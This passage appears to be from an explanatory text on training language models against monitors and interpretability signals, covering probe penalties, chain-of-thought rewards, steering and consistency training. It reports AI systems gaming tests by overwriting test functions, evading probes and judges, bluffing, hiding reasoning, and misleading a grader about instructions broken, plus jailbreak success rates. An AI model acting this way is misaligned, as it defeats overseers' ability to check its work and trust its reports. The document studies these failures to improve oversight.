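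Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, go further and propose a stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, which for a given task is

$$I(c;a\mid x)=\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x,c)}{\pi(a\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi(a\mid x)$ is the probability of the action averaged over all the texts the model might write. The value is zero if the text tells nothing about what the model will do. For the two coding models above, on a single task and counting only whether the text mentions the shortcut, it is 0.36 bits for the first and 0.03 bits for the second. Once a penalty has removed all the mentions, it is zero for both, so this reward would work against the penalty. It also depends on the action, unlike $P(c)$, which means that training can strengthen the connection between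 what the model writes and what it does.

Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them because of earlier training against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. In models without this problem, monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses from the chain of thought, and the text became more relevant to the final answer.

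The reward doesn't require good reasons, because a text that only states the action at the end is already highly informative about it. The formula also measures how informative the text is to the model rather than to a human reader. The results with monitors are therefore more important than a rise in mutual information. They are an independent check because the training used no monitor, just as the non-guided attributions were for models trained on highlights.

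## Can a probe on a model's internals serve as a training signal?

A penalty on the chain of thought can miss a decision that the model makes without writing anything down. Some researchers therefore reward or penalise the score that a probe computes from the model's activations, such as the estimated probability that the model is lying. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, argue that probes are valuable training signals because they also reward "good internal processes for arriving at that output". But they warn that a monitor may become unreliable once it is a training target.

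Their argument assumes that the probe reads something the output depends on, which isn't guaranteed.

### What a probe reads

Researchers fit a probe to activations from labelled examples, and the probe uses whatever differences in the activations distinguish the labels. Some of those differences may help produce the labelled behaviour, while others only occur alongside it.

Suppose a coding model sometimes cheats on its tests. Let $z$ be 1 if a task contains a loophole and 0 otherwise, and suppose two activations encode $z$, $h_1=az$ and $h_2=bz$. The model cheats when the margin $m=ch_1$ is large enough. A probe with the score $s=vh_2$ separates the two kinds of task perfectly, even though the decision doesn't depend on $h_2$. If developers add the penalty $\lambda s^2$ to the loss, the penalty's derivative with respect to $b$ is $2\lambda v^2bz^2$, and its derivatives with respect to $a$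 and $c$ are zero. Training therefore shrinks $b$ until the probe's score no longer separates the tasks, but the model cheats as before.

Even with a probe on the right activation, training can lower the penalty without reducing the model's reliance on the loophole. With $s=vh_1$, the penalty acts on $a$, but the reliance is the product $ca$. If training lowers $a$ from 1 to 0.1 and raises $c$ from 2 to 20, the penalty falls by 99% and the margin stays at 2. Weight decay discourages this but doesn't rule it out. The derivative of the margin with respect to $z$ is $ca$, so in this example a gradient penalty can't fall unless the reliance does. A gradient covers every weight between the feature and the answer, including those after the layer the probe reads, which the probe doesn't cover.

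A penalty on a probe's score is mechanism-targeted only to the extent that the score measures something the model's answer depends on. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the same difficulty with a plan to make a hiring model race-blind by penalizing its internal concept of race. Training could rotate the concept into a different direction or disperse it, and a linear probe would no longer detect it. Fel and colleagues penalize a concept's attribution instead, which avoids part of this problem.

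Behaviour can also change while the probe's score stays the same. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to judge programs. The models received one reward for judging a program correct, which the checker couldn't verify, and another for giving an input that revealed a bug. With some reward values, the models learned to bluff. In one group of tasks, a model's honesty collapsed, but a linear probe fitted before training could still recover the truth from its activations. A reward for representing the truth internally would have corrected little in that model.

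### A loss or a reward

Developers can put a probe's score into the loss and differentiate through it, or use the score as part of the reward in reinforcement learning. Let $y$ be the text the model writes and $s_\theta(y)$ the probe's score for the activations behind that text. The average score changes with the weights in two ways:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[s_\theta(y)]=\mathbb E\big[s_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta s_\theta(y)\big].$$

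The first term changes how often the model writes each text, and the second changes the activations behind a text without changing the text itself. Differentiating through the probe uses the second term. Policy-gradient methods use only the first, because they treat the probe's score as a plain number, as they do a grader's score for a chain of thought.

The input-gradient penalty was strong because training could differentiate through the explanation. Training can differentiate through a probe just as directly, but doing so is also the easiest way for it to change the score without changing the behaviour. In the coding example, $b$ shrinks because training differentiates through the probe.

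A reward has no such direct path to the activations. It makes texts with bad probe scores rarer, which is useful if those are the texts in which the model cheats. This works only if the probe reads activations from the model's output. If it reads only activations from the prompt, every output for that prompt gets the same penalty and the effects cancel.

Developers can remove the second term by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy reads the text that the trained model has written, and its weights never change, so the penalty depends only on that text and not on the trained model's activations. The frozen copy and its probe act as an automatic grader, which makes the penalty text-targeted by the definitions used here, even though the score comes from the copy's activations. This is not a drawback when developers want to change the text itself, as with false claims,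 but it matters more when they want to change an unstated reason for a decision.

In experiments, training against detectors of this kind has sometimes produced evasion instead of honesty. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that the outcome depended on the detector's accuracy, the amount of exploration during training and how strongly training kept the model close to its original version. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) argues that a probe penalty in policy-gradient training creates an incentive to change only the text. It also reports that a strong enough penalty, combined with strong regularization toward the original model, reliably produced honest models.

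### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

The best-known positive result comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company, which studies what happens inside neural networks. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims. The reported figures come from Goodfire itself.

Checking facts is expensive, so the researchers did it once and trained probes to imitate the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, searched the web and labelled claims in Gemma's long answers as supported or not. One probe learned to locate claims and another to estimate whether a claim was false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma receives a separate prompt to keep, retract or correct what it wrote. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and the original Gemma scores whether the new text is legible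 and on topic. The reward is the product of these scores.

The reward probes ran on a frozen copy of Gemma throughout training. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about \$3,818, compared with an estimated \$344,064 for using Gemini with web search each time.

The headline result is a 58% fall in hallucinations compared with the original model, but that figure describes a whole system. It includes the probes running alongside the model and the choice of the best of 32 attempted corrections for each flagged claim. The researchers divide it into three parts:

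- 10 points came from the trained model writing fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 points came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
- 13 points came from the corrections and retractions themselves.

The first part is the clearest measure of what training did to the model's ordinary writing. Much of the second comes from the system around the model. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* post reports that an untrained Gemma with the same inserted corrections gained 24.9 of those points. Without inserted corrections, the trained system reduced hallucinations by 31%. The model made an average of 63.4 checkable claims per answer after training and 63.6 before, so it hadn't simply learned to say less.

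The probes also kept working on the trained model. For one training run, the researchers used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 corrections, and the success rates were essentially the same with activations from the frozen copy as with activations from the trained model. When the probes that detect false claims flagged a claim in the trained model's answers, they were right 85% of the time, and they caught 56% of the false claims.

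The probes read a frozen copy of the model, so changing the trained model's representations could never have raised its reward. The experiment therefore doesn't really compare how hard it is to change behaviour and representations, though Goodfire concludes that behaviour was far easier to change. It mainly shows that 360 steps of training on text didn't disturb the representations as a side effect, which means a developer can go on using the probes as monitors. Prasad and colleagues say that more optimisation could plausibly change the result.

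The evaluation also has a weakness, because it uses much the same Gemini prompts and tools that produced the probes' training labels. If Gemini wrongly labels a certain kind of claim as true, the probes can learn the error, the model can learn to write such claims, and the evaluation will count them as true. The researchers audited some of the labels by hand to guard against this.

### Penalising a model that cheats on its tests

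Developers often want to penalise behaviour that the rest of the reward encourages. *Steering RL Training* (2025), a benchmark by ariaw and colleagues, tests this with reward hacking, getting the reward without doing the task as intended. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole that let the model's code replace the function meant to test it. Before training, the model used or tried to use the loophole in 0.09% of its attempts. In every run without an intervention, the model learned to exploit it within about 80 to 100 steps, and the resulting models did so in 79% of test problems.

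The researchers tested several monitors, each both as a penalty, which lowers the reward of a flagged attempt, and as a screen, which removes the attempt from training. They didn't differentiate through the probe. With the probe as a penalty, the model didn't learn to hack in any of three runs, and no run contained more than three hacked attempts, although the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. With a simulated monitor, which used the correct labels but with 10% flipped at random, the model learned to hack in one of three runs, and the average hacking rate was 15%.

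The researchers suggest that the probe may detect precursors of reward hacking, but the two accuracies aren't comparable. A run had about 51,000 attempts and at most three hacks, so nearly all of the probe's errors must have been false alarms. Its 80% accuracy is almost no evidence of how often it would have missed a hack.

The simulated monitor's failure has a simpler explanation. The model earned 0.5 points for correct formatting and 3 more for passing the tests, and the penalty was 3 points. Let $q$ be the share of honest attempts that solve the problem, $\mu$ the share of hacks the monitor misses and $f$ the share of honest attempts it wrongly flags. The average rewards are

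$$\text{hacking: } 0.5+3\mu,\qquad \text{honest attempt: } 0.5+3q-3f,$$

so honesty pays more only if $q>\mu+f$. For the simulated monitor, $\mu+f=0.2$, and the untrained model solved about 20% of the training problems. On problems harder than average, hacking paid better even though the monitor was right 90% of the time. A larger penalty would have reversed this, at the cost of punishing innocent answers more.

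This formula counts false alarms and misses equally, so averages alone don't explain why the probe did better. Chance might explain it, since even if a third of all probe runs failed, three in a row would still succeed about 30% of the time.

When the researchers used the probe for screening, the model learned to hack in one of three runs. Across all the runs that ended in hacking, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points from start to finish. In two of these runs, both of which used screening according to the appendix, the model's responses changed in ways that may have helped hacks get past the monitor. One run used the probe as the monitor, and the other used a language model as judge. The researchers consider this evidence only suggestive because so few runs showed it.

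### Ten runs instead of three

Probe penalties did worse in a larger follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). It used the same model and loophole but trained for twice as many steps and repeated each experiment ten times. When the penalty came from a probe trained on data from other settings, the model learned to hack in most runs, and it ended up slightly worse at programming than before training. The probe in the first benchmark was trained on hacks in the same kind of task, which probably helped.

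Wong and colleagues ran their probes on the model being trained, so its activations could drift. To measure the drift, they gave the same text to the trained model and the original one, then subtracted the probe's score on the original from its score on the trained model. Scores run from 0 to 1. A negative difference means that training has lowered the probe's score for the same hack, making the hack harder to detect with the probe.

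| Use of the probe | Reward hacking | Drift in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, probe trained on other settings | In most runs | −0.24 |
| Penalty, probe trained on three earlier runs, repeating those runs | In no run | 0.00 |
| Penalty, same probe, new runs | Suppressed | −0.32 |
| Screening | Still occurred | None |

The earlier theory is right that a reward has no gradient through the probe, but the probe's scores still drifted. An update that makes a text more likely also changes the activations behind it, and texts whose activations happen to score well receive more reward. In runs with a probe penalty, the model first found hacks that the probe had missed from the start, and the scores drifted only after hacking had become common. A developer who tested only the final model could easily conclude that the drift came first.

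The probe's scores drifted more in the new runs in the third row than in the runs that failed, even though the new runs look successful by hack count alone. A developer who kept the probe as a monitor would therefore be relying on unreliable scores. Repeating the same runs avoided the drift, but this is likely too expensive for most large training runs.

Stronger penalties reduced hacking but tended to increase drift. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the usual weight, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers. Simulated monitors with random errors suppressed hacking at least as well as the real ones, even when they were less accurate. A model can learn to exploit a probe's errors because, unlike random errors, they recur on the same kind of text.

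Easier problems also reduced hacking. Without any monitor, models learned to hack in all runs on the hard problems, compared with 60% of runs on the easy ones. This fits the inequality above, since easier problems raise $q$, and suggests that a probe works best as a reward when the model can easily do what the developer wants.

Results on false claims support this. In a second task, Wong and colleagues rewarded the model for biographies that were detailed, accurate and well written, and it learned to invent facts because detail raised the reward so much. A simple probe penalty had no effect. An improved version, with a lower threshold, screening and easier problems, reduced the hallucination rate by only 9 points, while an improved language-model judge reduced it by 86. The probe had detected 68% of the false claims in its own training data but only about 30% of those that appeared as hacking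 spread. Prasad and colleagues never rewarded the number of claims, so their model had little to gain from inventing them. In a third task, the model could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The improved probe cut this by about 22 points, to the level of a model trained without that incentive.

### The rule against training on internals

Some writers on AI risk argued long before most of these experiments that nobody should train on interpretability signals. Steven Byrnes (2026) quotes two of them in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly removes the thoughts and partly makes them harder to detect. In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called training on such signals the "Most Forbidden Technique". He argued that developers should train only on a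 model's final output, because they need the tools that show how the model reached it to find out when the model misbehaves.

Byrnes accepts this for the straightforward version of the idea in language models, which he thinks is almost certainly a very bad idea. He defends a different design, which he thinks the human brain uses. A person can feel distress on learning that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward must respond to something inside its learned model of the world. Yet people don't generally lose the ability to notice suffering. Byrnes attributes this to a separation between beliefs, which are updated by prediction errors, and desires, which are updated by rewards. The reward depends on the beliefs but doesn't directly change them, so it creates no gradient that would corrupt the information it depends on.

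A frozen copy gives a language model a limited form of this separation, because training can't change how the copy computes the activations that determine the reward. Those activations can still misrepresent what the trained model writes. Byrnes added a similar qualification a few days after publishing: if a system happens to find a deceptive plan that the detector misses, the reward will make the system repeat that plan more often, even though no gradient created it.

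Critics of detached probes, which supply a score but no gradient, mainly object that reinforcement learning is designed to find high-reward behaviour without a gradient through the reward. They expect it to find the probe's mistakes too, only more slowly. In the coding experiments, loophole use made up 0.09% of attempts before training. At 256 attempts per step, that is only about 18 examples in the first 80 steps, but they were enough for the behaviour to take over. An evasive response that occurs once in 10,000 attempts would appear about ten times in one of Wong and colleagues' 400-step runs. Their algorithm also compares each attempt with 15 others at the same problem. If one attempt is rewarded and the other 15 fail, its reward is almost four standard deviations above the group's average, so training reinforces it strongly.

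Training doesn't always lead to evasion. A model that can easily earn the reward honestly will find many honest examples for every evasive one, and regularization penalizes strange responses. Prasad and colleagues' result is consistent with that, but their training was short by industry standards, and the critics are concerned with what happens as training gets longer.

The case for research in this area doesn't depend on probes being safe to train on today. Probes can supply feedback where checking every answer would cost too much, and existing results vary with the task, the probe and how developers use its score. Wong and colleagues released their environments so that others could further study when probes fail. Opponents worry that companies will adopt a technique once it appears to reduce bad behaviour, before they have evidence that their monitors still work. That is a good reason to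 study the monitors along with the behaviour, as both the Goodfire paper and the follow-up benchmark did.

### Keeping one measure out of training

Most people in this debate could accept the weaker rule that, whatever developers train on, they should keep at least one good measure of the same behaviour out of training and use it only to check the result. Ferreira and colleagues did this with their non-guided attributions. For reward hacking, running the full set of original tests can serve as this check, since the model's code can't replace them.

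Some defenders of probes argue that the rule is easier to follow for internals than for a chain of thought. A developer can train one probe on the middle layers and keep another, trained on different layers and data, for checking. After training, they can fit a new probe to the model's current activations. But there is only one chain of thought, and if a plan disappears from it, nobody reading it will find the plan.

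The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Withheld measures help only if they fail for different reasons from the one used in training, and different monitors may share weaknesses. When Wong and colleagues trained against one language-model judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by between 30% and 34% on the same responses. This supports the pessimistic view of monitors that read text, but it also suggests that probes could fail together, since they may share training labels or respond to the same superficial features. Prasad and colleagues tested whether the probes they had used in training still worked, not whether a separate probe would have exposed a problem.

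Developers can also do more with text than the comparison suggests. They can cut off or alter a chain of thought and see whether the answer changes, or compare it with what the model does. They can also check it against the activations, as Boppana and colleagues did with their probes. If training on text has made the text misleading, developers may still be able to detect this from the internals, but they have fewer ways to check if training has made the internals misleading as well. This favours training on a narrow signal, such as a probe for false claims, and leaving general deception probes out of training.

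A measure withheld from training can also influence it through the developer's choices. Suppose half of all training runs produce an honest model, and a withheld probe flags 90% of the deceptive models and none of the honest ones. A model that passes then has a 9% chance of being deceptive. If training on a related probe weakens the withheld one so that it flags only half of the deceptive models, that chance rises to 33%.

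Now suppose the withheld probe still flags 90% of deceptive models, but only one run in ten produces an honest model. The developer rejects each flagged model and trains again until one passes. The probe never contributes to a loss or a reward, yet the model that passes has a 47% chance of being deceptive. A developer who reports that a model passed should also report how many earlier models failed.

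## What other ways are there to make training reach the computation?

A penalty on a probe's score does not act on the layers after the probe, but a penalty on the gradient of the output with respect to the same activations does. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, penalised this gradient in image classifiers. Their method is closely based on the input-gradient penalty but does not require anyone to draw a mask.

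### A gradient penalty along a concept

Choose a layer and let $a(x)$ be its activations for image $x$. The rest of the network, $g$, computes the output from them. If the vector $h$ is the direction in which the activations move when the shortcut appears in an image, the penalty is

$$\lambda\big(\nabla_a\, g(a(x))\cdot h\big)^2.$$

The expression in brackets is the rate at which the output changes as the activations move along $h$. Ross and colleagues penalised a derivative for each marked pixel, while this method penalises one derivative for the whole concept.

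To find $h$, an annotator only needs to say which images contain the shortcut. With $t=1$ for those images and $t=0$ for the others, and bars for averages,

$$h=\sum_x\big(a(x)-\bar a\big)\big(t-\bar t\big).$$

This is proportional to the average activation with the shortcut minus the average without it, so the shortcut doesn't have to be in a particular part of the image. Dreyer and colleagues brightened the hand X-rays in one class of a bone-age task, hid a message in the lowest bits of the pixel values in one class of skin images, and put a timestamp on photographs of tench, a kind of fish. They also used an existing shortcut in celebrity photographs, where people wearing collars rarely have blonde hair. A mask for the brightness or the hidden message has to cover the whole image, so the input-gradient penalty suppresses useful features too.

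The table gives the accuracy of one network, VGG-16, on test images that all contain the shortcut.

| Method | Brightness | Hidden message | Timestamp | Collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 49.8 | 34.9 | 43.5 | 82.8 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 49.8 | 42.8 | 49.6 | 91.2 |
| Direction added to all activations in training | 69.0 | 49.5 | 60.9 | 90.4 |
| Direction removed at test time | 77.4 | 49.0 | 62.6 | 60.8 |
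| Gradient penalty along the direction | 77.7 | 57.0 | 62.6 | 92.6 |

This test doesn't use gradients, so it is good evidence that the network's reliance changed. Accuracy on images without the shortcut fell by at most 1.9 points for this network, but by up to 5.5 points for two others. The penalty added about 20% to training time, compared with 73% for the input-gradient penalty.

Dreyer and colleagues freeze every layer up to the one where they measure $h$, because otherwise the direction could stop representing the concept. Freezing also prevents training from lowering the penalty by hiding the concept from the measurement, as happened in the coding model with two activations. But the penalty still measures the later layers only at the training examples, so those layers can have flat spots there, like the cubic model's.

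A poorly chosen direction leaves a larger gap. If adding the shortcut moves the activations by $\Delta$, and the cosine of the angle between $\Delta$ and the penalised direction $h$ is $s$, then the part of $\Delta$ perpendicular to $h$ has length $\sqrt{1-s^2}$ times that of $\Delta$. The network can respond to that part without penalty, and its length is 44% of that of $\Delta$ for $s=0.9$ and 80% for $s=0.6$. Dreyer and colleagues measured a cosine above 0.9 for the formula given here and below 0.6 for directions taken from the weights of a linear classifier, the more common method. A classifier's weights give the direction that best separates two groups of activations, which can differ from the direction in which the activations move when the shortcut appears. Heat maps for the two kinds of direction often looked equally good, but the classifier directions gave lower accuracy after correction.

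With several classes, penalising the gradient of the summed class scores would leave another gap, because a shortcut can raise one score and lower another by the same amount. Dreyer and colleagues therefore give each score a random sign for every image. If $g_i$ is the gradient of class $i$'s score along $h$, the average penalty is then $\sum_i g_i^2$, which is zero only if no class score is sensitive to $h$. Developers can also penalise the gradient for a single class, so that a network can avoid using timestamps to identify a tench but still use related features to recognise a digital clock.

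### Training with a direction removed

For language models, researchers have mostly tried to stop fine-tuning from creating a bad habit in the first place. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can start to misbehave in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, researchers choose directions that represent unwanted concepts and remove them from the activations throughout fine-tuning. For a direction $d$ of length 1, each activation vector $v$ becomes

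$$v-(v\cdot d)\,d.$$

After fine-tuning, they stop removing the directions and use the model normally.

A model with two activations shows why this can work. Let the margin be $m=c_1v_1+c_2v_2$, where $v_1$ carries the unwanted concept. The derivative of the answer loss with respect to $c_1$ is $v_1$ times the derivative with respect to $m$. With $v_1$ set to zero, $c_1$ gets no training signal, and the model has to fit the data using $v_2$. When $v_1$ is restored after fine-tuning, $c_1$ still has its original value, whether that was 0 or 2. The method can therefore prevent new reliance on a concept, but it doesn't remove existing reliance. In a deep network, later layers might also rebuild the concept from other features.

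A developer could instead stop training early, which requires no knowledge of the model's internals. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models had learned 93% of the coding task on average before emergent misalignment appeared. According to the paper, concept ablation offers a better trade-off than early stopping but requires repeating the interpretability work for each model.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, use a penalty instead of removing anything. They use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into tens of thousands of features, to look for features that changed when a model became misaligned. A feature qualifies only if strengthening its effect makes the original model misbehave and reversing it makes the misaligned model behave better, a test that probes don't have to pass.

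The penalty compares each selected feature $z_k$ with its value in a frozen copy of the original model:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\,z_k-z_k^{\text{orig}})^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\,z_k^{\text{orig}}-z_k)^2\Big].$$

Here $K^+$ contains features that rise with misalignment and $K^-$ those that fall. Changes in the harmless direction cost nothing.

Fine-tuning trained Llama-3.1-8B to do something bad in one area, such as giving wrong financial advice, and the penalty was meant to keep this from spreading to other areas. Averaged over six areas, the penalty cut emergent misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers became 2.72 percentage points more common, and performance on the intended task fell by 4.14%. However, misalignment returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for much longer. They found evidence consistent with the model using other features or layers to produce the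 same behaviour, which would be cosmetic compliance inside the network.

### Adding the unwanted direction

Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, aims to keep a model from acquiring a trait such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) by adding the trait's persona vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning. Like the concept direction in the image classifiers, this vector is a difference between two averages, here the average activations with and without the trait. Researchers stop adding it after fine-tuning. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model doesn't need to shift in that direction to fit the data because the added vector already supplies the shift.

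Suppose fitting the training data requires a trait of strength 1. The weights contribute $s$ and the added vector contributes $\alpha$, so training stops when $s+\alpha=1$. Without steering, the weights end at $s=1$, and the trait stays in the model. With $\alpha=1$, they end at $s=0$, and removing the vector removes the trait. With $\alpha=-1$, the weights compensate and end at $s=2$, even though subtracting the vector looks like the more natural way to fight a trait.

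*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports this reversal in another team's experiment. When the team steered a model away from a misalignment direction during full fine-tuning, broad misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%. Steering by the same amount in a random direction lowered it, and so did projecting out the misalignment direction, as concept ablation does. The difference between steering and projection makes sense because weights can cancel a constant shift but can't restore what the projection removes every time. The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model with a single run for each condition, so the numbers may not replicate.

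The sum $s+\alpha=1$ also assumes that the vector captures the whole trait, which it clearly didn't in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers raised the traits from 4–34% to 89–100%. At the largest steering strength, sycophancy was still 28–76% and hallucination 70–95%.

The hallucination vector had a much larger effect on refusals. The fine-tuned models had become willing to help with harmful requests, and steering made them refuse many of these requests again. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on HarmBench, a test made of such requests.

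| Model fine-tuned on hallucinated answers | Attacks that succeeded, no steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Developers can't count on side effects being welcome, as this one was. With the sycophancy vector, the largest model's compliance with unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59% on another test, while its score on a third test improved slightly. General knowledge and coherence hardly changed in any of these runs, so a developer who checked only those and the trait would have missed the effect on refusals. Each result comes from a single run, and Tang and colleagues chose the largest model's layer by scaling from the layer used in the smaller model, instead of searching for the best one.

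A direction can also suit one kind of fine-tuning but not another. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a comparison in which low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, used the misalignment persona, while full fine-tuning on the same code data didn't. A developer who finds a direction with low-rank fine-tuning may therefore block one that full fine-tuning would never have used in the final training run.

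Later training can also bring the behaviour back. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) studied steering edits written permanently into the weights. Further fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit, even when much of the original behaviour returned. Across 20 runs, the share of the edit that training reversed did not correlate significantly with how much of the behaviour returned. Checking that the edit is still in the weights is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model's behaviour.

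### Consistent outputs or consistent activations

These methods all assume that acting on internals gives better control than acting on outputs. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They wanted models to ignore irrelevant parts of a prompt, such as a user's opinion about the right answer or a role-play that disguises a harmful request. They paired each clean prompt with a wrapped version that added one of these distractions.

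The output method records the model's own response to the clean prompt and trains the model to give that response to the wrapped prompt. The activation method trains the activations on the wrapped prompt to match those on the clean one. Its loss is

$$\mathbb E_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}})-h^{\text{orig}}_{t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\big\|^2\Big],$$

where $h_{t,l}$ is the activation vector at token $t$ and layer $l$, and the target comes from the model before training. The average covers all layers, but only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because training on every token was unstable.

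Each cell in the table gives the rate before training, after activation training and after output training. Higher is better for the rate of avoiding sycophancy. Lower is better for the success rate on ClearHarm, a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

| Model | Sycophancy avoided (%) | Successful jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 64.0 / 61.7 | 54.4 / 16.9 / 2.1 |
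| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 82.4 / 80.0 | 71.3 / 13.5 / 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 73.3 / 74.0 | 88.8 / 72.4 / 33.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 80.1 / 79.5 | 76.4 / 56.3 / 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 86.7 / 89.2 | 67.8 / 52.2 / 2.9 |

Activation training and output training did about equally well on sycophancy, but output training stopped far more jailbreaks on every model. Irpan and colleagues had expected activation training either to fail or to work much better than output training, and they say they were wrong. Using both together on Gemini did no better than output training alone.

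Output training led to more unnecessary refusals than activation training. On harmless requests that look harmful, Gemini answered about 94% before training, 88% after activation training and 76% after output training. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers selected the final models, since some settings that improved safety less also produced fewer refusals.

A likely reason for the weaker jailbreak results is that activation training matches activations only at the end of the prompt, so the model can still attend to the distraction while it writes its response. In a preliminary test without training, Irpan and colleagues copied the clean activations into the wrapped prompt. Copying them at every layer raised the share of non-sycophantic answers from 49% to 86%, while copying them at one layer raised it only to 65%. As with attention penalties, changing only part of the computation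 lets the information through elsewhere.

Output training has no such gap for the prompts it covers. It adds the distraction and trains the output to stay the same, much like the changed inputs that Heo and colleagues used for images. This requires no knowledge of how the model processes the distraction. It also didn't make the processing more alike, since the distance between the clean and wrapped activations in Gemma 3 4B rose during output training. The result counts against simply preferring methods that target internals, but it is little evidence for text-targeted penalties, because output training here acts on the answer rather than an explanation of it.

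### Descriptions that must rebuild an activation

Another approach leaves the computation alone and trains a written description to match it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did this at Anthropic with two extra language models. The verbalizer receives an activation vector $h$ from the target model and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor sees only the description and has to produce the original vector. Training minimises

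$$\mathbb E\big[\|h-\text{AR}(z)\|^2\big],$$

where $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction.

Both begin as copies of the target, but the method changes only the explainer, never the target's weights. The target can't comply cosmetically because it isn't trained to comply. If a developer rewarded the target for what its descriptions contain, the problems with probe rewards would return.

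After initial training on summaries, the descriptions explained about 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60 to 80%. Because the two models learn together, they could develop a private code that allows good reconstruction but means something different to a reader. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and found only small losses in reconstruction. In early experiments without the initial training on summaries, some descriptions turned into garbled text while reconstruction improved.

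A description can reconstruct activations well and still miss what matters to the output. Suppose an activation vector has two independent parts, one with variance 1 that determines the answer and one with variance 9 that has no effect on it. A description of only the second part explains 90% of the variance, while a description of only the first explains 10%. The objective counts everything in the activations, whether or not the model uses it.

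The researchers tested whether a description reflected something the model used by editing the description and measuring the effect. When Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet, a description of its activations at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time.

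Individual claims in the descriptions are often false. The error rate stayed about the same throughout training, so improving the reconstruction doesn't make the claims more accurate. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that don't.

The method can still reveal reasons that a chain of thought omits. During training, Claude Mythos Preview broke an instruction not to use macros and then added a variable stating that it hadn't used any. It wrote no reason for this, but the descriptions referred to misleading a grader. In a check of Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model suspected it was being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned this suspicion in its own text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that such percentages are useful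 for comparing evaluations but not for measuring how strongly the model believes something.

### Reasoning that predicts other answers

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) trains the model that writes the explanation and gives the answer. The model answers a question that contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the same question without the cue. A second language model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue, the chain of thought and the answer, then predicts the model's answer to the question without the cue. A correct prediction counts as a sign that the chain of thought is faithful.

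The method gives extra weight to a chain of thought only when the simulator needs it to predict correctly, so just stating the answer earns little. This avoids a weakness of the mutual-information reward. The simulator also isn't trained along with the model, so the two can't develop a private code as easily as a verbalizer and reconstructor could.

When a chain of thought fails the test, the original model rewrites it to mention the cue's influence. Training then makes the rewritten version more likely and the failed one less likely. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B had to judge whether it was wrong to eat a husband's donut, and the user suggested that it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed without saying that the suggestion had influenced it. After training, it reasoned that the act was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's view, and gave the same answer as before.

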